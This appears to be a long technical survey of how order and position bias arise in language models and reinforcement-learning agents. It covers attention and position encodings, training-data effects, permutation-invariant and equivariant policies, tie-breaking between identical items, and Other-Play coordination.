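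Position encodings, which make attention depend on where tokens stand, can lead a language model to favour some positions. A decay mask lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them, which favours nearby tokens. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, RoPE also favours nearby tokens, but more weakly than a decay mask does.

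Over many layers, this preference for nearby tokens competes with the advantage of early ones. For a decay mask of strength *m*, Wu and colleagues calculate that influence peaks at a distance of

x* = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With *m* = 1, the peak is about 7 tokens back in a 12-layer network and 14 tokens back in a 24-layer one. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, and stronger decay moves it towards the end.

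A test of the theory used small attention-only networks that had to find the label of a matching item among eight. The right answer appeared equally often in every place during training, so the data did not favour any place. Deeper networks still favoured early places more than shallower ones did, whichever position encoding they used. Decay masks reduced this preference more than RoPE did. This is causal evidence about architecture, although the networks and the task were far simpler than a language model choosing a product.

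Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on full-sized models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They measured how strongly a small change in each token affected the probability of the predicted next word, then compared the results with predictions that included residual connections. Over 30 combinations of models and text collections, the average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. When they strengthened or weakened attention relative to the residual connection in six models, the influence of early and late tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

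Chowdhury found the same U-shape in a Qwen2 network with random weights, with or without RoPE, so the shape does not require training. Both papers measure influence, but neither shows that it determines accuracy or choice. A token can strongly influence the output by counting against an option. Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to choices. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, models kept choosing early candidates although their attention patterns varied substantially.

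### What training data can teach

The clearest evidence that data can set the direction of a preference comes from dense retrievers, which turn questions and documents into vectors and rank documents by similarity. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight base models separately on four training sets. The passage that answered the question was always at the beginning of the document in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. The fourth set mixed the three positions equally. Each set had about 41,000 examples and the same range of document lengths.

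In all eight models, retrieval worked best for the position that the training data had emphasised. Training on balanced data reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. BERT-base, one of the eight, scored 53% lower at its worst position than at its best after training on late passages, and 14% lower after balanced training. The models had started with different slight preferences, which the training data overrode.

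This is strong causal evidence, but about positions within a document. Choosing from a list of options may work differently.

Language models could learn from ordinary text that what comes first is important. Yu and colleagues note that news articles put key information first and that in MS MARCO, a common training set for search, most relevant passages come early in their documents. Search results and "best of" lists also put the strongest items at the top, so a model might learn to expect better items there. This is plausible but remains a conjecture until someone trains the same model on ranked and on shuffled lists. Models could also learn to prefer a letter from answer keys that use some letters more often than others, which *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found in model-written questions.

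Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small language models from scratch on different recall tasks, using lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list, in any order, tended to start with the first words. Models that had to recall only the last few words favoured the end. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall became U-shaped, with better recall at the start and end of the list than in the middle.

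The early preference also depended on architecture. A recurrent network, which reads one item after another, showed it too, but T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. Salvatore and colleagues then disrupted attention in the layers that focused most on the first token. This removed the early advantage but often lowered recall across the whole list as well.

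In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data where the right answer was always first or last. With a causal mask but no position encoding, the networks learned to favour only the first position. With a position encoding, they learned to favour both ends, and accuracy dropped in the middle. No other training data they tried produced this U-shape, so the U-shaped influence of an untrained network does not guarantee U-shaped accuracy after training.

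Later training can change a preference a model already has. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* includes two models and the chat or instruction-following versions trained from them. The table gives their accuracy on MMLU, in percent, with every right answer moved to one letter.

| Model | All at "A" | All at "B" | All at "C" | All at "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
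| Vicuna-33B, trained from it | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct, trained from it | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

The further training moved the best position from "A" to "C" in one pair and from "C" to "D" in the other. The architecture stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change. The comparison does not show which part of the training data was responsible.

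Reward models are one possible source of position bias in language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this bias in strong reward models and warns that they could pass it on to the models they are used to train.

Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Llama-30B avoided "C" when given no worked examples but favoured it when given five. The models Nowak and colleagues tested on random words also relied on such cues.

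### From the chosen option to its letter

A model that answers with a letter has to choose an option and find its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict information from a model's activations, to identify the winning option at different points in the prompt.

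They then reassigned the letters at random, without moving the options, and applied the same probes. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the winner's position but not its new letter. Just before the answer, the probes could identify the letter but not the position. This suggests that the models choose an option first and convert it to a letter later.

A probe shows only that information is present, so Wong and colleagues also copied activations from one run of the model into another run with a different correct letter or option. Copying the part of the activations that the probes used had almost no effect just after the options, but copying it at the last token before the answer restored the first run's answer. The causal evidence is therefore good for the late letter step but weaker for the early choice.

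The researchers also copied a single feature related to correctness between runs, at the line break after each option. In Llama, when the letters changed between the runs, this restored 87% of the original answer's advantage if they matched options by letter, and none if they matched them by content. Some information at the options is therefore already tied to the letters, which complicates the sequence.

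*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside networks, also reports strong evidence that models compute the answer's place in the list and then look up its letter. If so, position bias could enter when the model chooses an answer, and label bias when it produces the letter. Removing the letters would then eliminate only the label bias, as seems to have happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Wong and colleagues measured neither bias, so this connection is an inference.

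Models link items less reliably in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models statements such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They swapped activations between prompts and found that the models combine three signals: the position of the pair, the word in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer.

With 20 groups of linked words, the position signal controlled the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from nearby groups. A model choosing from a long numbered list might likewise confuse a middle candidate's number with its neighbour's. But this confusion would scatter answers around the right candidate, so it would not explain the strong preference for the front of the list in *Overwhelmed by Choice*.

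### Facts that no single cause explains

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, describes the size of option bias as well established and its direction as disputed. The causal mask alone cannot explain the direction, because Llama-30B and Falcon-40B-Instruct both have one, yet Llama-30B did best when the right answers were at "A" and Falcon-40B-Instruct did best when they were at "D". A fixed preference for one position cannot explain it either, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two tools but the first of two products.

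The strength of the effect also varies within a single architecture. GPT-5.2, for example, shows a much larger gap in Chinese than in English. The model's uncertainty could explain some of this variation. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study of four commercial models in which position bias was statistically detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

Yin and colleagues found that models favoured the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. This reversal is the hardest fact to explain. A constant bonus for first place, or for the letter "A", would favour the same position or label at every level of quality.

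Differences in influence between positions could produce the reversal if position multiplies the model's assessment of a résumé instead of adding to it. Suppose three equally good résumés are weighted by the three-layer shares from the example above, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. If each résumé is above the model's standard and worth +1, the first scores highest. If each is below the standard and worth −1, the scores are −0.45, −0.25 and −0.30, so the middle one scores highest. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern, favouring the first of three résumés at the highest level and the middle résumé at the three lower levels.

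This explanation is a conjecture fitted to a known result, and it does not match Llama 3 8B, which did not favour the middle option. Researchers could test it by changing the strength of attention in an open model, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did. If the explanation is right, a change that increases the preference for the first of two strong résumés should also increase the preference for the second of two weak ones.

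## Do reinforcement-learning agents depend on the order of their inputs?

Most reinforcement-learning agents depend on the order of their inputs, because an ordinary network has separate weights for each input slot. Training fits each slot's weights to the input that slot receives. If a slot later receives readings from a different sensor, the network still multiplies them by the old weights.

Order can matter even when the slots hold interchangeable items. Suppose an agent decides which of two machines of the same type to service, and training has produced these scores:

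service machine 1 = 1.0 × wear in slot 1

service machine 2 = 0.8 × wear in slot 2

The weights for slots 1 and 2, which are 1.0 and 0.8, differ only by chance, for example because they started from different random values. Machine X, in slot 1, has a wear of 5, and machine Y, in slot 2, has a wear of 6. Multiplying wear by weight gives X a score of 5.0 and Y a score of 4.8, so the agent services X although Y is more worn. If the machines swap slots, Y scores 6.0 and X scores 4.0, so the agent services Y.

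It is easy to confuse three claims about such agents:

- A trained agent fails when somebody shuffles its inputs.
- The result of training depends on the numbering chosen at the start.
- The agent favours one of several equivalent items because of its number.

Only the last describes a preference. In the example, it appears when both machines have a wear of 5, because machine 1 then scores higher, 5.0 to 4.0. An agent can fail on shuffled inputs without having such a preference. For example, an agent whose inputs are a position, two speeds and an angle has no equivalent items to choose between. Training can also work better under one numbering than another even if the finished agent favours no number.

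### Shuffling the inputs of a trained agent

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) built an agent that works with its inputs in any order. They tested it on four simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart (5 inputs), walking with a legged robot (28 inputs), playing the video game Pong (196 patches of the screen) and driving a racing car (256 patches). The table gives average scores on the first two tasks.

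| Agent | Pole, usual order | Pole, shuffled | Walking, usual order | Walking, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 593 | 38 | 2,700 | 232 |
| Order-free agent | 472 | 471 | – | 2,576 |

Shuffling cost the ordinary network over 90% of its score on both tasks. The order-free agent avoids this by sending each input to its own copy of one small network. All the copies share the same weights, so no weight belongs to a particular slot. Copy *i* produces two vectors, a key *k_i* and a value *v_i*, and an attention step pools them into a code:

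code = a(q, k₁) v₁ + a(q, k₂) v₂ + … + a(q, k_n) v_n

Here *q* is a vector that does not depend on the observation, and *a* measures how well each key matches *q*. The code is a sum, so it does not depend on the order of the inputs. An ordinary network then turns the code into an action.

The slot no longer identifies the sensor, so each copy has to infer what it is reading from how the reading changes over time and in response to the agent's last action, which the copy also receives. The last action matters most for the walking robot, whose joint readings cover the same range and move in similar ways. This inference takes a few steps in every episode (one run of the task), which Tang and Ha give as the reason for the lower score with the pole.

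In these tasks the slot number identifies which sensor a reading comes from. Shuffling destroys that information, so the ordinary network's collapse is not evidence of bias. The test resembles crossing a robot's wires, and Tang and Ha suggest coping with such a fault as one practical use of their design.

They also reshuffled the inputs repeatedly during an episode. In the top row of the next table, the order stays fixed throughout each episode.

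| Reshuffled | Pole | Walking | Pong | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
| Every 200 steps | 318 | 2,493 | −2 | 774 |
| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |

After a reshuffle of their inputs, the agents still did well at walking and driving. They did worse at the pole task, and in Pong they went from a perfect score to almost certain defeat. In the pole task, the likely reason is that the copy at slot 2 still holds a memory of another sensor after a reshuffle and has to identify its input again. This explanation fits Pong less well, because the copies there see only the last four frames.

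*Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics* (2026) tested a different network, Co⁴, in the same set-up and reported higher and steadier scores on a pole-balancing task, with and without shuffling.

An agent does not need attention to be insensitive to input order. In *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, Pedersen and Risi (2022) require only that training not fit any weight to a particular input slot. Their network gives each input its own copy of a small shared network and averages the copies' outputs. They tested it on three small control tasks with two to six inputs.

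In the easier task of keeping an upright pole balanced, where the maximum score is 500, their network scored 485 when the order of its inputs changed between episodes and 482 when it changed every five steps. An ordinary recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, scored 173 and 23 in the same two conditions.

A version without memory scored 496 in both conditions. Its action depends only on the current set of readings, so it has no memory for a reshuffle to disrupt. But such networks were hard to train, and the search usually failed to find a working one within 5,000 rounds.

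### Shuffling the actions

Tang and Ha's agent tolerates shuffled inputs but not shuffled actions, because its last layer has a fixed slot for each action. Actions are harder to identify than sensors, since an agent can recognise a sensor from its readings but has to try an unlabelled action to find out what it does.

Pedersen and Risi extended their network to handle shuffled actions in the balancing task, where the two actions are left and right. Each action gets its own copy of a second shared network. Both copies receive the same message, so they can respond differently only if their memories differ. Random noise at the start of each episode makes the memories differ.

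The extended network did well when the shuffled order stayed fixed during an episode and worse the more often it changed. The first action after each change is in effect random. If an agent has only two opposite actions, trying one reveals what both do, but an agent with dozens of actions might need many tries.

The problem is easier when each action refers to an item that the agent can observe. In *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026), simulated firefighters choose which fire to fight while fires appear and go out. An ordinary network would have a numbered output for each fire. PLATO instead summarises the team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of its members' features, scores each fire by comparing its features with this summary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

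If the fires are listed in a different order, each fire keeps its probability. This works because the network can identify each fire by its location and size, whereas a bare motor command has no such description.

### Numbering 50 stocks before training

Marzban, Delage and colleagues (2021), in *WaveCorr*, tested whether the order in which stocks are numbered before training affects the result. Their policy takes the price histories of 50 Canadian stocks and sets the share of the money to put into each. They trained their new network, WaveCorr, and a competing one, CS-PPN, on many random orders of the same stocks. Each network kept its order after training, so the experiment did not test the effect of reordering a trained agent's inputs.

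On later prices, ignoring trading costs, WaveCorr earned an average of 48% a year and CS-PPN earned 35%. The standard deviation of the annual return across the random orders was 1 percentage point for WaveCorr and 5 for CS-PPN.

The rival depends on order because it combines stocks with a convolution, a set of weights that slides along the list. With five stocks and a window of five centred on each stock in turn, the window at stock 1 covers only stocks 1 to 3, since the rest extends past the start of the list. That layer therefore computes stock 1's output without any data from stocks 4 and 5. If the stocks were numbered differently, the layer would fail to combine different pairs.

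WaveCorr's layer combines every stock with the whole list. In simplified form, the output for stock *i* is

w₀xᵢ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_m x_m + b

where *x* stands for a stock's data, *m* is the number of stocks, and the *w*s and *b* are learned. No pair is out of reach under any numbering.

Marzban and colleagues call the property behind this design asset permutation invariance. Let 𝓑 be the family of all functions that the architecture can compute, one for each setting of its weights. The family has the property if, for every reordering σ,

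{σ⁻¹ ∘ B ∘ σ : B in 𝓑} = 𝓑

The function σ⁻¹ ∘ *B* ∘ σ reorders the stocks, applies *B*, and then puts the outputs back in the original order. The same architecture must be able to compute this function with some other weights, but the function need not equal *B*.

This property constrains a single network very little, because a family of rules can have it even when every rule in the family chooses stocks by number alone. An extreme example is the family of 50 rules "put all the money in stock 1", "put all the money in stock 2" and so on. Renumbering the stocks turns the first rule into, say, "put all the money in stock 7", which is also in the family.

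*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Resource Allocation Problems Through Permutation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Cai, Lim and Wynter, 2021) uses a stricter definition that requires each individual policy to be permutation equivariant (called "invariance" in the paper). None of the 50 rules meets this condition, but an equal split among all the stocks does.

WaveCorr meets only the looser definition. Its weights *w₁* to *w_m* belong to numbered slots, so if training gives slot 7 a large weight, slot 7 keeps it whichever stock later moves in. The definition does guarantee that the numbering of the stocks never prevents training from finding a good policy.

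An ordinary fully connected network also meets the looser definition, since its weights can be reordered to match a new order of the stocks. If the initial weights of all slots come from the same random distribution, and the training method treats the slots alike, no numbering has an advantage on average. But the trained network can fail when its inputs are shuffled, so the first two claims need separate tests.

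Marzban and colleagues chose the looser definition because a strictly equivariant policy cannot learn facts about particular stocks. It could respond to two price histories that are moving together now, but it could not store the fact that stock 7 usually falls when stock 12 rises.

Cai and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the policy is less likely to fit accidental patterns and can learn from any selection of stocks. Choosing 10 stocks out of 50 gives about 10 billion training problems. They show that the potential saving in data grows exponentially with the size of the selection if the problems are only weakly correlated. But most selections of 10 share stocks with many others, so the real saving should be far smaller.

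Some of the rival's 5-point spread may come from chance variation in training rather than from the numbering. The researchers kept the initial weights fixed while they reordered the stocks, so each new order also paired the stocks with different initial weights. In two other tests without trading costs, they kept the order of the 50 stocks fixed and varied the initial weights. The rival's standard deviation was then 4 points in both tests, and WaveCorr's was 3 points in one and 5 in the other.

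A new numbering changed the rival's return about as much as a new random start did, but it changed WaveCorr's return clearly less than a new start did. The experiment is good evidence that WaveCorr is insensitive to the numbering, but weaker evidence that the numbering especially harmed the rival.

### The order of teammates

In multi-agent learning, the input to each agent's network usually describes the other agents in a numbered list, so the same scene has many equivalent descriptions, as with the ten machines. In a battle of ten against ten, an agent that sees its 9 allies and 10 enemies could receive them in up to 9! × 10! different orders, or about 1.3 trillion.

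Training covers only a tiny fraction of these, but the duplication still wastes experience. An ordinary network has to learn "ally 2 is wounded" and "ally 5 is wounded" separately, because they involve different weights.

In StarCraft battles and simulated football, Park and colleagues' order-free system generally learned as well as earlier systems or better. Its main version had about a third as many parameters as one strong competitor in the ten-a-side battles. Performance improved further when they also removed order dependence from the mixing network, which combines the agents' individual estimates into one value for the team. These systems differ in more than how they handle order, so the results do not isolate the effect of making a system order-free.

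Xu, Bollig and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made a closer comparison. One central network controlled 4, 5 or 8 agents that had to spread out over as many landmarks. The researchers used either an ordinary network or an equivariant one, with the same learning method and the same number and width of layers. Each equivariant layer computes

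output for agent i = v(xᵢ) + tanh(u(average of all x))

where *v* and *u* are small networks that all agents share. The equivariant network earned more reward at all three team sizes. With eight agents, the ordinary network had almost twice as many parameters, which might have made it harder to train. With four, the two were about the same size (10,900 parameters against 11,650), so size cannot explain the difference there.

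A network that shares weights across agents can still depend on their order if it also receives slot numbers. A transformer without a causal mask is equivariant to the order of a list of agents, but developers often add a learned vector to each agent's data for its identity or its place in the list. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, measured the effect with three agents and three landmarks. They shuffled the list, returned each output to the agent it belonged to, and compared the most probable actions before and after.

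About half of the actions changed, but the underlying probabilities shifted only moderately on average. This suggests that many of the changes were between nearly tied actions, as with the language models' flips, so the agents did not necessarily act worse.

A low rate of changed actions can be misleading, because shuffling the agents has little effect when they all choose the same action. When Thakur and Singhal penalised order-dependent outputs during training, the share of changed actions fell from 50% to 20%, but the share of steps in which all three agents picked the same action rose from 19% to 74%.

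With four agents, the two strongest penalties made all the agents choose the same action at every step. These two policies earned the best and worst returns of the six compared. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results do not establish how much the uniform behaviour reduces the return.

A shuffle test must also move everything that belongs to an agent. *MAWAM* (2026), which presents a model for robots that handle objects together, distinguishes this kind of shuffle from one that changes only a robot's identity code and leaves its data in place. Moving a robot's camera views, state and actions as a block to another place in the list should only reorder the model's outputs. Even then, the model is only approximately equivariant, because one learned vector stays with the input position.

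### When agents decide in turn

Some systems choose a team's actions one agent at a time, and each agent sees the earlier choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that early agents then influence later ones. If the turn order follows the agents' arbitrary numbering, a change in the team's behaviour after renumbering is an ordering artifact.

But the turn order can also serve a purpose. *PMAT* (2025) considers the case where one agent's best action depends on what a pivotal teammate does, so it helps if the teammate decides first. Its method lets the agents whose observations matter most to the team's result go first. *AOAD-MAT* (2025) trains a model to predict which agent should decide next. In both systems the order depends on the situation, so it is part of the decision.

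Turn order can be part of the task. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that simulated network defenders did substantially worse when the attacker and defender moved in random order within each step. Moving before or after an attacker changes what a defender can do, so this is not index dependence.

### Does an agent prefer a number?

There is little direct evidence that agents favour an item because of its number. A good test would give an agent several items with identical data, record which number it chooses, and repeat this over many training runs. None of the experiments above did this. Tang and Ha's inputs measured different things, and Thakur and Singhal's agents were in different places. Marzban and colleagues report returns and risk but not how much money went to each slot.

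A single agent with an ordinary network will almost inevitably prefer some machine numbers to others. Each slot has its own weights, so the network will rarely give identical machines exactly equal scores. The open questions are how strong these preferences are, how much they reduce performance, and whether separately trained agents prefer the same number.

An agent's decisions can depend on how its inputs are numbered without favouring one of two identical items. WaveCorr's formula gives every stock's own data the same weight, *w₀*, and adds the same total to each output. The rest of the network also processes every stock in the same way. Two stocks with identical data therefore receive equal shares of the portfolio, although renumbering the list could change the shares of all the stocks.

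The closest evidence comes from *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), which studies agents that learn to cooperate. Many training methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow. The paper argues that an inaccurate critic can make agents treat equivalent options differently. In a small test with four training runs per setting, agents trained with heavy reliance on the critic did better with partners from their own run than with partners from other runs.

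This suggests that each run produced its own arbitrary convention. If agents from every run had favoured the same numbers, partners from different runs would have matched. The result is therefore evidence that training can break ties between equivalent options, but not that it favours low numbers or any other particular number.

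## How can a policy choose between identical assets or actions?

A policy that treats identical items identically cannot choose one of them on merit, so something else has to settle the choice. Suppose two machines have the same wear, 5, and a single crew can repair only one of them at a time. Write *s* for the state (5, 5), *P* for swapping the two machines, and *f* for an equivariant rule that gives each machine a score. Then:

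Ps = s, because the machines are in the same state

f(Ps) = P f(s), because f is equivariant

f(s) = P f(s), by writing s in place of Ps

Swapping the two scores leaves them unchanged, so they must be equal. The same argument applies if *f* gives each machine a probability of repair, so neither probability can exceed one half. If the crew may also wait, the only deterministic equivariant rule is to wait, and both machines keep wearing out.

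This is a case of Curie's principle, which states that an effect cannot be less symmetrical than its causes. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, prove it for every equivariant function with the same short argument:

Sym(x) ⊆ Sym(f(x))

Here Sym(*x*) is the set of changes, such as swaps or rotations, that leave *x* unchanged. Smidt and colleagues also trained one network to turn a rectangle of four points into a square and another to turn a square into a rectangle. The first learned quickly, but the second never succeeded, however long it trained, because a square has no feature that determines which way to stretch it. The second network's output gave the two directions equal weight.

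Averaging two good answers can produce a bad one. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, give the example of minimizing x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which has its lowest value, 0, at both x = −1 and x = 1. A network that treats left and right alike would return the average of these points, x = 0, where the curve rises to a local peak of 1. Similarly, a repair crew sent to the midpoint between two machines would repair neither machine.

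### Adding the missing asymmetry

Xie and Smidt keep the network equivariant and give it one more input, drawn at random from what they call a symmetry-breaking set. For the two machines, the set could contain the markers (1, 0) and (0, 1). The policy receives the wear and a marker *b*, and repairs the marked machine. Swapping the machines also swaps the marker, so the repair follows the machine:

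f(Ps, Pb) = P f(s, b)

Each single decision favours one machine, but the procedure as a whole favours neither, because both markers are equally likely.

A marker can break a tie between identical machines only if it changes whenever those machines trade places. A marker that ranks ten identical machines from first to last changes under every possible reordering, but there are millions of such rankings. Sending one crew to repair one machine requires only ten possible markers, one per machine, because the policy doesn't need to distinguish between the other nine.

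Physicists distinguish two ways symmetry can break. In explicit symmetry breaking, the rule favours one outcome, as when a crew always starts with machine 1. In spontaneous symmetry breaking, the rule favours neither outcome, but each use of it still produces one or the other, as with a coin toss. If the training records show machine 1 repaired in half of all ties and machine 2 in the other half, the data contain no asymmetry for a network to learn, even if the network is able to learn one, so it needs an extra input to select one machine.

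### Who bears the cost of a tie-break

Most systems break ties without a marker. Common functions for finding the highest score return the first of several equal scores, so the lowest-numbered option is often chosen even though no one decided that it should be. In ordinary trained networks, accidental differences between the weights usually settle the choice before any such rule applies.

The harm a tie-breaking rule can do depends on which effects of past choices persist in the system. Suppose a plant runs one of two identical pumps each day for a year, and the policy cannot observe their wear.

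| Rule | Days run in a year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest number in the list | 365 and 0 | The pump listed first takes all the wear |
| Random draw | About 183 and 182, give or take 10 | Staff cannot predict which pump will run |
| Persistent identity, such as the lower serial number | 365 and 0 | The same pump takes all the wear, wherever the list puts it |
| Rotation | 183 and 182 | The system must remember whose turn it is, and both pumps grow old together |

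If the policy can observe wear and runs the less worn pump, the lowest-number rule does almost no harm. Pump 1 runs on the first day, pump 2 runs on the second because it is now less worn, and they are equally worn again on the third. The yearly totals are 183 and 182 days, as with rotation. Repairs even out in a similar way, since a machine that has just been repaired is no longer tied with the other. Machine 2 is always the one that waits under the fixed order, but the wait is short.

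A fixed rule is easy to check afterwards, but people can exploit it. If an inspector always visits the lowest-numbered of several equally risky factories first, managers at the others know they have time to prepare. A random draw prevents this, but anyone who wants to reproduce the decision later needs a record of the draw.

Breaking ties by a persistent identity, such as the lowest serial number, prevents the order of the list from changing the choice, but it does not make the choice fair. If the items belong to different people, as tools in a registry do, the supplier with the higher serial number loses every tie. Rotation shares the work equally, but when one pump is meant to be the backup for the other, equal wear means that both will approach failure at about the same time.

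### Ties that come from the description

In *Planning or Learning*, a maintenance study from September 2026, Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat used a fixed order to settle ties. They simulated six bearings and one crew that could service at most one bearing per step. One of their methods, a simple threshold rule, serviced bearings with less than a quarter of their life left, starting with the one closest to failure. The fixed order applied only when bearings were equally close to failure, so the order matters very little.

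The other main method without learning was a planner that searched 20 steps ahead for the cheapest schedule with no failures. It also used a fixed order to choose between equally good plans. To keep the search manageable, the planner capped each bearing's remaining life, so a bearing with 300 steps left and one with 2,000 could get the same value. This false tie is harmless as long as the cap is at least as long as the planning horizon, because neither bearing will fail within the plan.

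The inputs to the study's reinforcement-learning agents could obscure a more important difference between bearings, which is how many steps they have left. For each bearing, the agent received the fraction of its life that remained and whether it had failed. The shortest-lived bearing lasted 515 steps and the longest-lived 2,803. With 10% of life left, the shortest-lived has about 52 steps to go and the longest-lived about 280, but the agent receives the same numbers for both. An equivariant policy with only these inputs would have to treat them alike.

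An ordinary network can learn which slot holds the short-lived bearing, so here the slot number helps predict how long a bearing will last. In one version of the simulation, a repaired bearing had the same lifetime as before, so the slot number stayed informative. In another, each repaired bearing received a random lifetime from one distribution shared by all six, so a bearing's slot number no longer helped predict its lifetime after the first repair.

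Attaching an identity to each item preserves such information without tying it to a slot. *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) does this for a policy that trades 50 futures and currency contracts. The policy's attention layers are equivariant, which Wood and colleagues say makes the assets "anonymous". Without identities, the policy would treat a bond contract and an oil contract with the same recent prices the same way, although they respond differently to interest rates.

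DeePM therefore adds a ticker embedding, a learned set of numbers for each contract, to that contract's data before the network compares the assets. If the list is reordered, each contract keeps its embedding, and the policy takes the same position in it. In WaveCorr, some learned weights belong to a slot in the list, whichever asset fills it.

A contract's embedding can store lasting facts about it, such as its sensitivity to interest rates, but also arbitrary effects of training. The policy may take different positions in two contracts with the same prices and economic role because their embeddings differ. A test that reorders the list would not reveal this preference, since each embedding stays with its contract rather than its place in the list.

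### Sharing instead of choosing

A policy does not need to break a tie between two identical items if it can give them equal shares. It can divide stock or money this way, but not a repair crew.

*Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) studied one warehouse that supplies many stores. In its design, every store has a copy of a small network with the same weights. Another network compresses the state of the whole system into a short summary that every copy receives. Two stores with the same data therefore get the same output.

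They prove that, in a specific setting, such a policy can approach the lowest possible cost as the number of stores grows, even if the summary stays the same size. A likely reason is that the stores affect one another mainly through the stock they share, and their random fluctuations partly cancel. If *K* stores have independent demand, total demand grows in proportion to *K*, but its typical random deviation grows only with √K. Relative to the total, the deviation shrinks as 1/√K, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 stores than with 100. A short summary of the total then describes each store's situation well.

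Treating the stores alike also reduced the amount of training data needed. With 20 to 50 stores, the network with shared weights did better on new data after training on 4 samples than an ordinary network did after training on 256. Each sample was a history of demand for one product at every store.

Portfolios can also be divided, so it may look suspicious when a trading agent puts all its money into one asset at a time. But this is no proof of index dependence, because the agent's reward may call for it. Suppose two assets have expected returns of 5.1% and 5.0%, and the agent earns reward only for return. With a share *w* in the better asset, the expected return is

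5.1w + 5.0(1 − w)

This is highest at *w* = 1, so the agent should hold only the better asset, however the assets are numbered. When the other asset becomes slightly better, the agent should move the whole portfolio to it, unless the cost of trading outweighs the gain.

A penalty for risk changes the answer. If two assets have the same expected return and the same variance σ², and their returns are independent, the variance of the portfolio is

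(w² + (1 − w)²) σ²

The portfolio's variance is lowest at *w* = ½, where it is half the variance of either asset alone. An agent that holds only one of these two assets is therefore making a mistake, but the numbering need not be the cause. If the agent still held whatever was in slot 7 after another asset moved there, that would be evidence that its choice depends on the index.

### Conventions that fail with strangers

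Arbitrary choices do more harm when two agents have to make the same one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a lever game in which two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

Agents trained together learn to earn a reward of 1 every time. Early in training, one agent may happen to pull lever 4 slightly more often than the others. Lever 4 then rewards its partner slightly more often, so the partner pulls it more too, and each agent's preference strengthens the other's until both always pull lever 4. Another pair may settle on lever 7 in the same way. An agent from the first pair and an agent from the second would earn nothing together. Across many separately trained pairs whose choices are spread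 evenly over the nine levers, agents from different pairs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one of its kind, so both players can identify it without agreeing on names or numbers for the levers. But agents trained together in the ordinary way avoid it, because it gives a lower reward than a successful convention for choosing one of the other levers.

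Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains an agent with a partner whose levers have been relabelled at random. It looks for the policy that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, *J* is the reward they earn together, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Always pulling lever 4 earns 1 only when the relabelling leaves lever 4 in place, so it averages 0.11. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, because no other lever pays the same. In the experiment, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever both in training and when paired with separately trained partners.

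*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that Other-Play does not settle every tie, because several incompatible policies can score equally well on its objective. Suppose the game has an eleventh lever that gives a reward of 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its average reward equals that of the lever that always gives 0.9, but no relabelling turns one into the other. Both score equally under Other-Play, so separate training runs may choose different levers.

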